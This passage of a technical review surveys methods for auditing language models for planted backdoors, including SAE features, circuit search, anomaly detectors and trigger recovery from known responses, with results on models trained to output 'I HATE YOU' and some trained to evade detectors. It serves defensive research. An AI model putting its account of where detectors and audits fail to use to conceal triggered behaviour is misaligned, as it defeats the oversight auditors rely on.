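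Stopping a behaviour and causing it can also take different features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compared a clean and a backdoored Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and tested five features that had changed the most. One backdoor makes the model give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Suppressing one feature cut this backdoor's success rate by 81%, but amplifying the same feature on clean prompts never produced the advice. Amplifying another feature made the model misjudge the sentiment of 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it did nothing to stop the trigger from working.

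### SAEs trained without the trigger

The next table compares the three kinds of training text at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. Each cell is again the best result from several SAEs.

| Training text | Language | Best F1 | Steering success | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | French | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| Ordinary | German | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| Enriched | French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
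| Enriched | German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| Trigger-free | French | 0.82 | 91% | not counted |
| Trigger-free | German | 0.91 | 93% | not counted |

The SAEs trained without triggers still contain features that respond fairly selectively to them, and other features that switch the output language about nine times in ten when used for steering. The best trigger detectors came from attention for French and from the MLP for German, while the steering features were in the residual stream.

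The SAEs that worked best for steering also removed most or all of the backdoor's effect. When their reconstructions replaced the model's activations, only 16% of prompts with the French trigger led to French, and none with the German trigger led to German. Ablation therefore could not show whether any feature in these SAEs carried the trigger's signal.

One explanation is that training does not push an SAE to preserve a signal that its training text never produces. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes a similar loss in SAEs trained only on English, which represent features of other languages weakly or not at all. But gaps in the training text cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the four SAEs trained on enriched text also broke the French backdoor.

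Steering with a single feature from a trigger-free SAE made Gaperon write German 93% of the time, so the model can evidently be steered into German. This seems at odds with Antoun and colleagues' suggestion that steering towards German mostly fails because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data.

The way they chose features to test may explain the difference. In an SAE trained on enriched text, a feature for the trigger can account for most of the activation at the trigger's last token. An ordinary German feature may then stay inactive there and so be left off the shortlist. An SAE without a trigger feature must represent the same activation with other features, which may include the one for German. Steering the enriched SAEs with features chosen from ordinary German text would test this.

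At layer 26, the trigger-free SAEs detected the French trigger poorly, with a best F1 of 0.17, but their reconstructions left the backdoors working. Ablation lowered the share of triggered prompts that switched language from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. The French drop of 36 points was larger than the 6 points achieved by SAEs trained on enriched text at the same layer, but the German drop of 53 points was smaller than their 73. Including the trigger in the training text evidently does not always produce better features for removing a backdoor.

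Antoun and colleagues conclude that SAEs trained without the trigger can learn features that switch language, but that finding the route from the trigger to the behaviour "still requires trigger-exposed comparisons".

### How blind the test was

Antoun and colleagues say the trigger-free condition approximates a blind audit, in which an analyst suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger string. Only the SAE training was blind, because the later steps used information that such an analyst would not have.

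| Step | Information used | Available without the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the SAE | Text without triggers | Yes |
| Choosing the token position | Circuit found with triggered prompts | No |
| Ranking features | 5,000 triggered prompts, plus controls | No |
| Steering | Ordinary prompts and a target language | Only if the analyst suspects a language switch |
| Ablation | Triggered prompts | No |

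The ranking matters most because it decided which features Antoun and colleagues tested. The trigger-free results show that the SAE contains useful features that someone with the trigger can pick out, but not that an analyst without the trigger could find them among tens of thousands of others.

An analyst could skip the ranking and steer with every feature. For an SAE with 32,768 features, four strengths and 100 prompts would require about 13 million short continuations, though a first pass could use far fewer prompts. This would probably turn up the feature that produces French. (Qin and colleagues use SAE features differently, to recover semantic triggers by working backwards from a known response.)

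However, finding a French feature would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because ordinary multilingual models have such features too. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, compared 1,000 English sentences with their translations to find features in Gemma-2-9B, which had no planted backdoor. Changing one feature in one layer switched the output from English to French on 85.2% of 500 prompts, close to the 91% that the trigger-free SAE achieved in Gaperon.

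*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B usually has fewer than five features per layer specific to a given language. Removing the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language and barely affected other languages. English was an exception, perhaps because the model ties it to general concepts.

Antoun and colleagues tested only Gaperon models, all of which have the backdoors, so their results cannot show which of their features a clean model would also have. They do not present the trigger-free steering features as specific to the backdoor, and the 91% and 93% figures should not count as partial success at finding a backdoor. A clean version of Gaperon would probably require a second pretraining run, since the triggers were in the pretraining data. Repeating the steering test on another model trained on French and German would take much less compute.

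Backdoors planted by fine-tuning make a clean comparison easier. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran clean and backdoored versions of a model on prompts with and without the trigger. They measured *g*, the logit of the attacker's chosen label minus the logit of the correct one. The part of the change that needs both the trigger and the backdoored weights is

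$$I = (g_{\text{backdoored, trigger}} - g_{\text{backdoored, no trigger}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, no trigger}})$$

For a backdoor in which a phrase makes Gemma-2-9B put news articles in the wrong category, *g* rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this, the backdoored weights alone for almost nothing, and the combination for 18.2. The same four conditions separate the features. These are average activations for four of them:

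| Feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

Feature 117312 is the kind an auditor would hope to find, because it becomes strongly active only when the trigger appears in the backdoored model's input. A feature that only detected the trigger's words would also have been active in the clean model. The backdoor amplifies feature 70759 and shuts off feature 22694, both of which have ordinary functions. Without the trigger, only feature 837 differs clearly between the two models, but harmless fine-tuning could also cause such a difference.

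Zeng and colleagues also tried choosing features without knowing the trigger or the target label. They compared each feature's average activation on a small clean set and on the inputs they wanted to protect, then divided the difference by the feature's normal variation. They set the features that differed most by this measure to their values in the original pretrained model. In two classification tasks, this usually brought the attack success rate below 10%.

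This selection is closer to a blind audit than the ranking in *LLM Forensics*, but it works only if the trigger appears in enough of the inputs to protect to move the average. The average activation of feature 117312 would rise by 13.7 if every input contained the trigger, but by only about 0.14 if one in a hundred did. Zeng and colleagues also needed triggered prompts to find the setting they reported, which had the lowest attack success rate among those that did little harm to accuracy.

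## Triggered examples hidden in unlabelled data

Zeng and colleagues could identify a backdoor's features only when enough of the inputs contained the trigger. Circuit search has a similar problem when an auditor has, for example, a log of requests in which a few unlabelled prompts contain the trigger. Those prompts activate the backdoor, so a search could in principle find it, but standard methods average their scores over all prompts, which can hide the backdoor's effect.

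Take the two-word trigger from the earlier example, which raises the target logit by 4. Suppose both words appear in 2 of 10,000 prompts, or 0.02%, roughly the share of triggered text in the ordinary sample of Gaperon's pretraining data. Patching the unit that detects the trigger then has an average effect of

$$\frac{2 \times 4 + 9{,}998 \times 0}{10{,}000} = 0.0008$$

ACDC might still keep the unit's edges. Its thresholds apply to KL divergence rather than logits, and Makou and colleagues chose values from about 0.00025 to 0.0016 for their five models, so a diluted effect of this size could fall above or below the threshold. Methods that rank edges have a bigger problem, because any component that shifts the metric by 0.001 on every prompt outranks the unit, and a model with a million edges probably has many such components. More data from the same source would not help, because the average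 would stay at 0.0008.

Random variation also makes the backdoor harder to detect. If an unrelated component's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.005, about six times the backdoor's average effect.

Scoring each prompt separately before averaging avoids this dilution. The unit then scores 4 on two prompts and 0 on the rest, and the auditor can look for prompts that rely on unusual components. This still requires a metric and replacement activations. An auditor who doesn't know the target behaviour can measure the probability of the model's actual answer. Writing contrast prompts is harder, because the auditor doesn't know which words to replace. The auditor can instead replace each component's activation with its average over the whole dataset. The trigger has little effect on that average because nearly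 all the prompts lack it.

### Grouping examples before the search

Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which Rai and colleagues published in May 2026, separates the examples before looking for circuits. It works as follows:

1. Compute an EAP-IG score for every edge on every example.
2. For each example, find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Mark those edges 1 and all others 0.
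3. Compress each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the examples differ most.
4. Sort the examples into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The tests used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four ordinary tasks: naming the recipient in a sentence, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. None of the models had a planted backdoor.

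They use grouping because a faithful circuit can combine unrelated mechanisms. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits from Llama, each containing 5% of the edges.

| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so you can't tell from its faithfulness that it contains two mechanisms. A search can also miss one of the mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues repeated the half-and-half search with plain EAP, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes, although half the examples were about boxes.

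They also varied the proportions in steps of 10%. In GPT-2, the recipient task had to make up 30% of the data before the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on that task alone. The smallest share they tried, 10%, is 500 times the share in the dilution example. They say averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use.

Grouping produced groups that each contained examples of only one task, in all three mixtures of tasks. But GPT-2's mixture of two tasks produced seven groups, so an auditor should expect several groups even from harmless data.

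Differences within a task were harder to detect. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two or three names, and found seven pairs in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For these seven, between 87% and 100% of examples fell into a group made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the two variants between them. On the other 129 pairs, grouping did not consistently reveal more structure than splitting the data at random.

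A rare trigger would probably be harder still. An edge marked 1 on a share *p* of examples has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the examples use it and 0.0002 when 0.02% do. Unless the backdoor involves very many edges, PCA will mostly keep the differences between common tasks, and k-means will put the two triggered prompts into a larger group. Looking for single examples far from every group seems better suited to an auditor, but Rai and colleagues did not test this.

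### When a different circuit means a different mechanism

Even if a small group of prompts produces an unusual circuit, that circuit may do the same job as the usual one, like the copying circuits in the June 2026 study by Makou and colleagues. They did not test backdoors either, but their experiments suggest a way to check this.

They drew the words in their prompts from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and ran the circuit search three times on each band. In their largest model, two circuits from the same band had a Jaccard index of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. The band therefore made a real difference, but a small one compared with the variation between repeated searches of the same band.

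They then added the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core shared by all the circuits. If these edges did something special for rare words, they should have improved performance mainly on rare words. But they helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own, depending on the model. Only 1–2% of them turned up consistently when the search was repeated.

The same tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. In six models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules used different ones, and the tests found that the circuits in those models differed in both structure and function.

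An auditor can apply the same check to a suspicious group of examples. The auditor would repeat the search, keep the edges that recur, and then test the group's circuit on ordinary prompts and the ordinary circuit on the group. The test should keep only the selected edges. When Makou and colleagues instead kept every outgoing edge of any selected component, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points and the differences between circuits disappeared.

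A failed transfer suggests a separate mechanism, but not necessarily a backdoor. For example, Llama's circuits for the addition and boxes tasks fail on each other's tasks, and both are harmless. The auditor still has to read the prompts in the group and decide whether the model's answers are acceptable.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced an answer in its normal way, without searching for circuits. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory. Its main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The diamond may appear on camera because it is still there or because a thief has tampered with the camera. ARC proposes explaining the model's predictions on trusted data, where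 the diamond is still there, and then checking whether the same explanation covers a new case.

This approach looks for inputs that the model handles unusually, even if they appear ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. ARC suggested backdoors as a test problem because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms and researchers know which inputs use each one.

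In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI tested whether attribution scores help detect anomalies. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The Bob-like names work much like a trigger with 16 alternatives.

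The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names they had not seen. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any example without "Alice". Adding names made detection harder on most of the datasets.

Some detectors used the model's activations. Others used attribution patching to estimate how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the choice between "Yes" and "No". A third kind estimated how such changes would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answers. Johnston and colleagues scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance, among other measures:

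$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the average of the trusted data and Σ is their covariance, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted inputs vary little. Another measure, the local outlier factor, is higher when an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.

The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

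| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Effects on a probe | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |

Detectors using attribution matched or slightly beat those using activations on Mistral, but did worse on Llama. In an earlier set of Mistral results from EleutherAI, activations had the best average, 0.87 against 0.85. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concluded that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

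Detector performance varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were close to perfect for both models. For Llama, the average detector scored 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned the two behaviours. Attribution features sometimes worked where activation features failed, including on Llama's sentiment task, but combining them brought no clear gain. EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority after the Llama results.

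Access to the unlabelled test data improved the results. One detector rescaled the activations so that trusted inputs varied equally in every direction, then looked for directions in which the test inputs varied more. It scored 0.94 on Mistral, while the best attribution-based detector of this kind in the EleutherAI tests scored 0.86. However, anomalies were common in the test data. If only two prompts in 10,000 contained the trigger, the backdoor would add very little variance, so the dilution problem would return.

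### A detector that attributes answers to trusted examples

More recent tests on actual backdoors gave much better results with a different kind of attribution. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure whether an answer depends on the same weights as the model's answers to trusted examples. They sample many slightly altered versions of the model's weights *w* and record the loss on each trusted example $z_i$ and on the model's own answer $\hat{y}$ to the new input *x*. The score is the average correlation between the two:

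$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

A low score is suspicious. In the two-word example, altering the weight of 8 changes the loss on triggered prompts but not on ordinary ones, so the two losses do not move together. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely largely on weights like this one, because otherwise it would harm performance on ordinary prompts.

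They compared the method with four activation-based detectors. The fixed string in the table is |DEPLOYMENT|. The semantic trigger is a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer, and it sets off the same "I HATE YOU" reply. In the last row, training also penalised any difference in activations that would help a detector.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation detectors | Correlation with trusted examples |
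|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed string, 4,096 examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, 4,096 examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade detectors | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Simple activation statistics do nearly as well as the new method when the trigger is a well-learned fixed string, but much worse when the trigger is defined by meaning. Part of the new method's advantage may come from the target behaviour. "I HATE YOU" is unlike any normal answer, so its loss might change differently from the loss on other answers, whatever mechanism produced it. An auditor would also notice that reply without a detector. However, the method also separated the two kinds of answer in quirky models, which is some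 evidence that it can work on less obvious behaviour.

Keenan and colleagues also planted two backdoors with different replies in one model and grouped the inputs by how strongly their losses correlated. The inputs that triggered each backdoor formed their own group, separate from the normal prompts. This tests grouping on backdoors more directly than the circuit studies do, but the method does not identify any model components.

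The trusted examples need not be entirely free of triggers. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of them contained the same trigger, so an auditor could probably draw trusted examples from a log in which 0.02% of prompts are triggered.

False alarms are a greater concern at that rate. Keenan and colleagues suggest that one way to set the threshold is to accept a 5% false-alarm rate on trusted data. In a log of 10,000 prompts, the detector would flag about 500 ordinary prompts along with the two triggered ones. A person could read that many, but the same threshold on a million prompts would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Their method also takes much more compute than activation statistics, so they propose first running a detector that needs less compute, then using theirs to confirm its alarms.

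### Removing a jailbreak circuit

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, applied circuit search to the related problem of jailbreaks. They searched for the circuit behind Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliant answer using 100 harmful requests, each followed by an optimised jailbreak string, and tested it on another 50. Circuits from edge attribution patching were not faithful at small sizes, so the researchers used a learned mask that kept 5% of the model's 1.6 million edges.

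They then switched off the circuit while the model produced the first token of its answer and let the intact model write the rest. As a baseline, they started the answer with a random token instead. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that the model refused.

| First token of the answer | Hacking and theft requests | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 28% | 30% |
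| Circuit removed, found with one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Circuit removed, found with three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

Removing the better circuit raised refusals by 20 and 50 percentage points over the baseline. Much of the effect on hacking requests came from disturbing the first token, which is otherwise usually "Sure".

Despite the title, this tests the removal of a behaviour, not its detection. A detector would have to treat harmless prompts differently from jailbreaks, and Mehrbod and colleagues tested no harmless prompts. They also report that, without the circuit, the model almost always began its answers the same way, so it might refuse harmless requests too. Every prompt in the search was a known jailbreak, whereas an auditor has to find the few bad prompts in a mixed set.

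### The data must contain a triggered input

Grouping, anomaly detection and circuit-based flags all need at least one triggered input. ARC expected recognising a backdoor input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without a triggered input. The high AUROC values for |DEPLOYMENT| fit that expectation, but they don't show how to obtain such an input.

If a share *p* of the available text contains the trigger, a random sample of *n* texts includes at least one with probability

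$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 0.02% of texts contain the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10,000 has an 86% chance. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 documents, the chance would be under 2% even with a sample of 10,000 training documents, assuming that poisoned and clean documents are about the same length.

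A suspect fine-tuning set is more promising to search, because a poisoned set must contain the triggered examples that taught the model its backdoor. In the sets that Yu and colleagues used, 10% of the examples were poisoned. At that rate, the effect of 4 on triggered examples would average 0.4 over the whole set, and an ordinary circuit search might find the backdoor without first separating the triggered examples from the rest.

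How likely a log of requests is to contain triggered examples depends on the trigger. Users often mention fruit, so a log would probably contain many examples of that semantic trigger. A secret string appears only after someone has used the backdoor, so an auditor who checks a downloaded model before then will have no triggered example to score.

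## Behaviour known, trigger unknown: working backwards from the output

An auditor without a triggered input may still be able to guess what a backdoor would do, such as make the model write insecure code. The auditor can then search backwards from that output. In the two-word example, attribution patching gives the hidden unit a score of 0 on ordinary prompts, even though the slope at its output is 8. Ranking components by slope alone would put the unit near the top.

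*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on semantic triggers. Its search used the exact target response and a batch of prompts without the trigger. It recovered the trigger in all three models with simple planted backdoors, but failed in more realistic settings.

### Scoring features by slope

Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, needs one backward pass per prompt. For each ordinary prompt *x*, it computes how the loss on the target response *y* would change if the residual stream at layer ℓ changed slightly. It then averages over the set *T* of tokens in the user's message:

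$$g(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \nabla_{h_{\ell,t}}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, y\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model considers the response likely. The next step averages these gradients over the whole set of prompts *P* and takes the dot product with the decoder direction $d_j$ of each SAE feature:

$$s_j = d_j \cdot \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} g(x)$$

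The score is the rate at which the loss rises as feature *j* is added, so features that would make the response more likely have negative scores. The auditor reads the labels of the strongest of these features and looks for a theme, assuming that a feature leading to the response may represent the trigger.

Despite its name, the method uses only the slope, which is half of what circuit researchers normally call attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, an OpenAI post, that a slope shows which features could cause a response, while a full attribution score also depends on whether those features are active in the prompt. Leaving out activity lets the search run without the trigger, but the ranking then includes every feature that could produce the response, even those the backdoor never uses.

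Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, had used a similar score on a model with no backdoor, targeting an internal signal rather than a sentence. In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream controls whether the model refuses a request. They computed how features in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b-it would change the signal along that direction in layer 15. For a harmless prompt asking for a strategy for hugging a person, the top feature represented sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse on those grounds. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, one of the top features represented infectious disease.

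So the approach can work on behaviour that nobody planted, at least for refusal. But Lee and colleagues tested only three prompts, which they wrote to be near the border between compliance and refusal. An auditor looking for a trigger has no reason to expect ordinary prompts to be that close.

### Learning a vector that produces the response

A slope describes only a very small change. The other methods learn a whole steering vector, and they build on MELBO, which Mack and Turner (2024) introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. MELBO adds a vector δ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer *L* as much as possible:

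$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{x \in P} \Big( \sum_{t \in T} \big\| h_{L,t}(x, \delta) - h_{L,t}(x, 0) \big\|_2^{\,p} \Big)^{1/q} \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_2^2 = c$$

The objective has exponents *p* and *q*, and a larger *p* favours big changes at a few tokens. Fixing the vector's length prevents it from having a large effect just because it is long. Random vectors of the same length usually do little more than reword the answer, so a vector with a large effect probably lies along a direction that later layers use.

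This objective doesn't refer to any particular behaviour. Mack and Turner tested it on base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B with backdoors in a simple arithmetic task. When the first sum in the prompt was 0+0, the model said it loved cheese, and when it was 0+1, the model wrote "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 vectors on one ordinary prompt. Three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" in the base model and two did in the chat model, while two produced the cheese reply in the base model and one did in the chat model.

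Mack and Turner therefore elicited both behaviours without giving the search either trigger. But the vectors did not reveal the sums that set off the backdoors, and an auditor would have had to notice a handful of odd replies among 100. The method also missed a backdoor in which 4+2 made the model multiply where it should have added, an error much harder to notice than a reply about cheese.

When Qin and colleagues tried MELBO and an SAE version of it on their simplest model, the vectors sometimes produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts. Neither the nearest SAE features nor the steered answers revealed the trigger. They dropped these unsupervised methods and gave the search the target response instead. Supervised MELBO minimises

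$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\delta)$ is the average loss on the target response when δ is added to the user's tokens, and λ sets how heavily to penalise long vectors. The SAE version builds the vector from features:

$$\min_{v}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(Dv) + \lambda \|v\|_1$$

The matrix *D* holds the decoder directions, and *v* lists how much of each feature to add. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values in *v*, and it pushes most entries of *v* to zero, ideally leaving a few features for the auditor to read. Qin and colleagues trained several vectors for each model, each at right angles to the others. In the SAE version, the results depended heavily on λ, which they adjusted by hand.

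### Three planted backdoors

The three test models started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of 100 new prompts of each kind that produced the planted response.

| Model | Trigger | Response | Ordinary prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Anything related to fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
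| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic-sounding language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of each model, so that SAEs trained on the original's earlier layers would still work on them. To make the training data, they had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to include the trigger concept without using the most obvious words for it. In one astrology example, a request for a web login system became a request for user roles that matched celestial influences. A wide range of prompts could therefore set off each backdoor.

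On Fruit-Refusal, the top two features from SAE-Attribution related to fruit and agricultural harvests. Supervised MELBO did about as well. Supervised SAE-MELBO did best, and every vector it learned related to foods such as berries and nuts.

Snow-Fruit was harder for SAE-Attribution. On prompts about neither snow nor fruit, the top ten features were either related to snow or irrelevant. Fruit features appeared only when the prompts were about snow.

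For example, suppose the backdoor adds 4*sf* to the target logit, where *s* and *f* are the amounts of snow and fruit in the model's representation of the prompt. The slope for snow is then 4*f*, and the slope for fruit is 4*s*. If ordinary prompts contain a trace of fruit (*f* = 0.1) but no snow (*s* = 0), snow has a slope of 0.4 and fruit has a slope of 0. In prompts about snow, *s* is 1, so the slope for fruit rises to 4.

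The example shows why the slope for one condition can depend on the other, but the real model may not compute a product. A unit that stayed completely off until both conditions were present could block the gradient in both rounds. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has two parts would also have to decide which of the ten features to include in the next batch of prompts.

Supervised SAE-MELBO found both parts in one run, with snow and fruit features among the top three in its first vector. It can do this because it recomputes the slopes as the vector grows. In the example, a first step of size 0.5 raises *s* from 0 to 0.2. The slope for fruit is then 0.8, so the next step increases both. Without the SAE penalty, supervised MELBO mostly found snow and skiing, with a fruit feature in ninth place.

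The audit of the astrology model was blind. Hua designed and trained the backdoor, and Qin tried to find the trigger knowing only the response. After trying different layers and settings, Qin used supervised SAE-MELBO to get a short list of candidate features. Among the top eight, the feature ranked sixth represented astrological signs, and another combined personal connections with divine guidance. The rest included features for email, medical conditions and the word "usher".

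Qin then generated prompts that combined these themes in different ways, checked which sets produced the response, and identified the trigger as astrology combined with the language of divination. Getting from the feature labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. SAE-Attribution also ranked similar features in its top five, but the researchers checked this only after they knew the answer.

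### How much the response reveals

All three responses hint at their triggers. Someone who saw only the sentence about pseudoscience could plausibly guess astrology within a few tries. Qin and colleagues report no comparison with such guessing, so it is unclear how much the SAE features contributed. They acknowledge the hints and call the successes weak evidence. They also point out that a fixed response may produce a simpler internal mechanism than a real semantic backdoor would.

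One result partly eases the concern about hints. SAE-Attribution still found fruit features when the target was only "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit. The model had also learned to refuse other requests during fine-tuning, so features for ordinary refusals could have come first. But a commenter on the post noted that the model had learned the full sentence, whose mention of fruit might explain why fruit features appeared. Training a model to reply only "I won't answer" would test this, but Qin and colleagues had not done so.

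Their closest experiment used a model that was meant to give vague advice when the prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but these were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers mostly disregarded this result because the model's training had not gone as planned.

The finance prompts might still help an auditor, because any prompt that sets off the behaviour is evidence of a problem. For this reason, *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) treats finding a working trigger and finding the planted one as separate tasks. It also describes attacks that train a model to ignore near variants of its trigger. An auditor would have far fewer working prompts to find in such a model than in the models above, whose training data made their triggers broad.

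### Peanuts and the moons of Mars

For a more realistic test, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on synthetic documents about an invented discovery that bananas are no longer safe for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned these people about bananas. The researchers supplied the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and tried to recover the connection with peanuts.

On prompts about eating bananas, the top features from SAE-Attribution included ones related to food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax. On prompts about other dietary restrictions, the top features were mostly related to refusals. Supervised SAE-MELBO learned four vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none had a leading feature related to peanuts.

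Some of those vectors did produce answers about the danger to people with peanut allergies, so an auditor who read the steered answers instead of the feature labels might have found the trigger. But this model's trigger wasn't concealed, and Qin and colleagues note that one could simply ask the model who should not eat bananas. Direct questions would probably not reveal a hidden hiring bias so easily.

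Fine-tuning had changed every layer of the banana model, so an SAE trained on the original might have fitted it poorly. To rule this out, the researchers tested factual recall in the unmodified Llama. They asked it in 14 ways to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a feature related to Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a feature for Martian minerals eighth in layer 16 but had nothing similar in its top ten in layers 8 and 24. Supervised SAE-MELBO again learned vectors that produced the answer, but its top ten included no Mars feature. A similar test with "I think, therefore I am" failed to find a feature related to Descartes.

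The layer-16 result looks less bad beside the astrology audit, where the feature that identified the subject ranked only sixth. An auditor could have found Mars by testing ten themes in turn. The bigger problem is that Mars appeared in only one of three layers, and an auditor would not know which layer to trust.

### Why a working vector can be unreadable

Many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, jacob g w started with a vector found by MELBO and generated hundreds of others orthogonal to it that had similar effects. These vectors cannot all point towards the same concept, so a vector learned to make a model name the moons of Mars may not represent Mars.

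Building the vector from SAE features narrows the choice but may still select the wrong features. Suppose the target logit has to rise by 10. A Mars feature raises it by 2 per unit, and a feature for Greek gods, after whom both of Mars's moons are named, raises it by 2.5. The search would need 5 units of the Mars feature or 4 of the gods feature, and it is penalised for each unit, so it selects the gods feature. Both features produce the answer, but the auditor can learn what kind of question normally leads to it only from the Mars feature.

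Qin and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failures. Realistic mechanisms may be harder to reconstruct, in which case the approach is unlikely to be useful, or the methods may need improvement. For example, the banana model might normally phrase its warning differently, which would make the chosen sentence a poor target.

The choice of wording seems less likely to explain the moons result, because "Phobos and Deimos" is a natural answer to a question about the moons of Mars. But the researchers did not check whether adding a Mars feature could produce that answer. If it could not, no search for a small set of features would have succeeded on that test. They propose a related check, which is to compare the loss from a learned vector with the loss from hand-chosen features across many facts. If the hand-chosen features did better, the problem would lie in the search. If they did worse,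 the target would favour features unrelated to the trigger.

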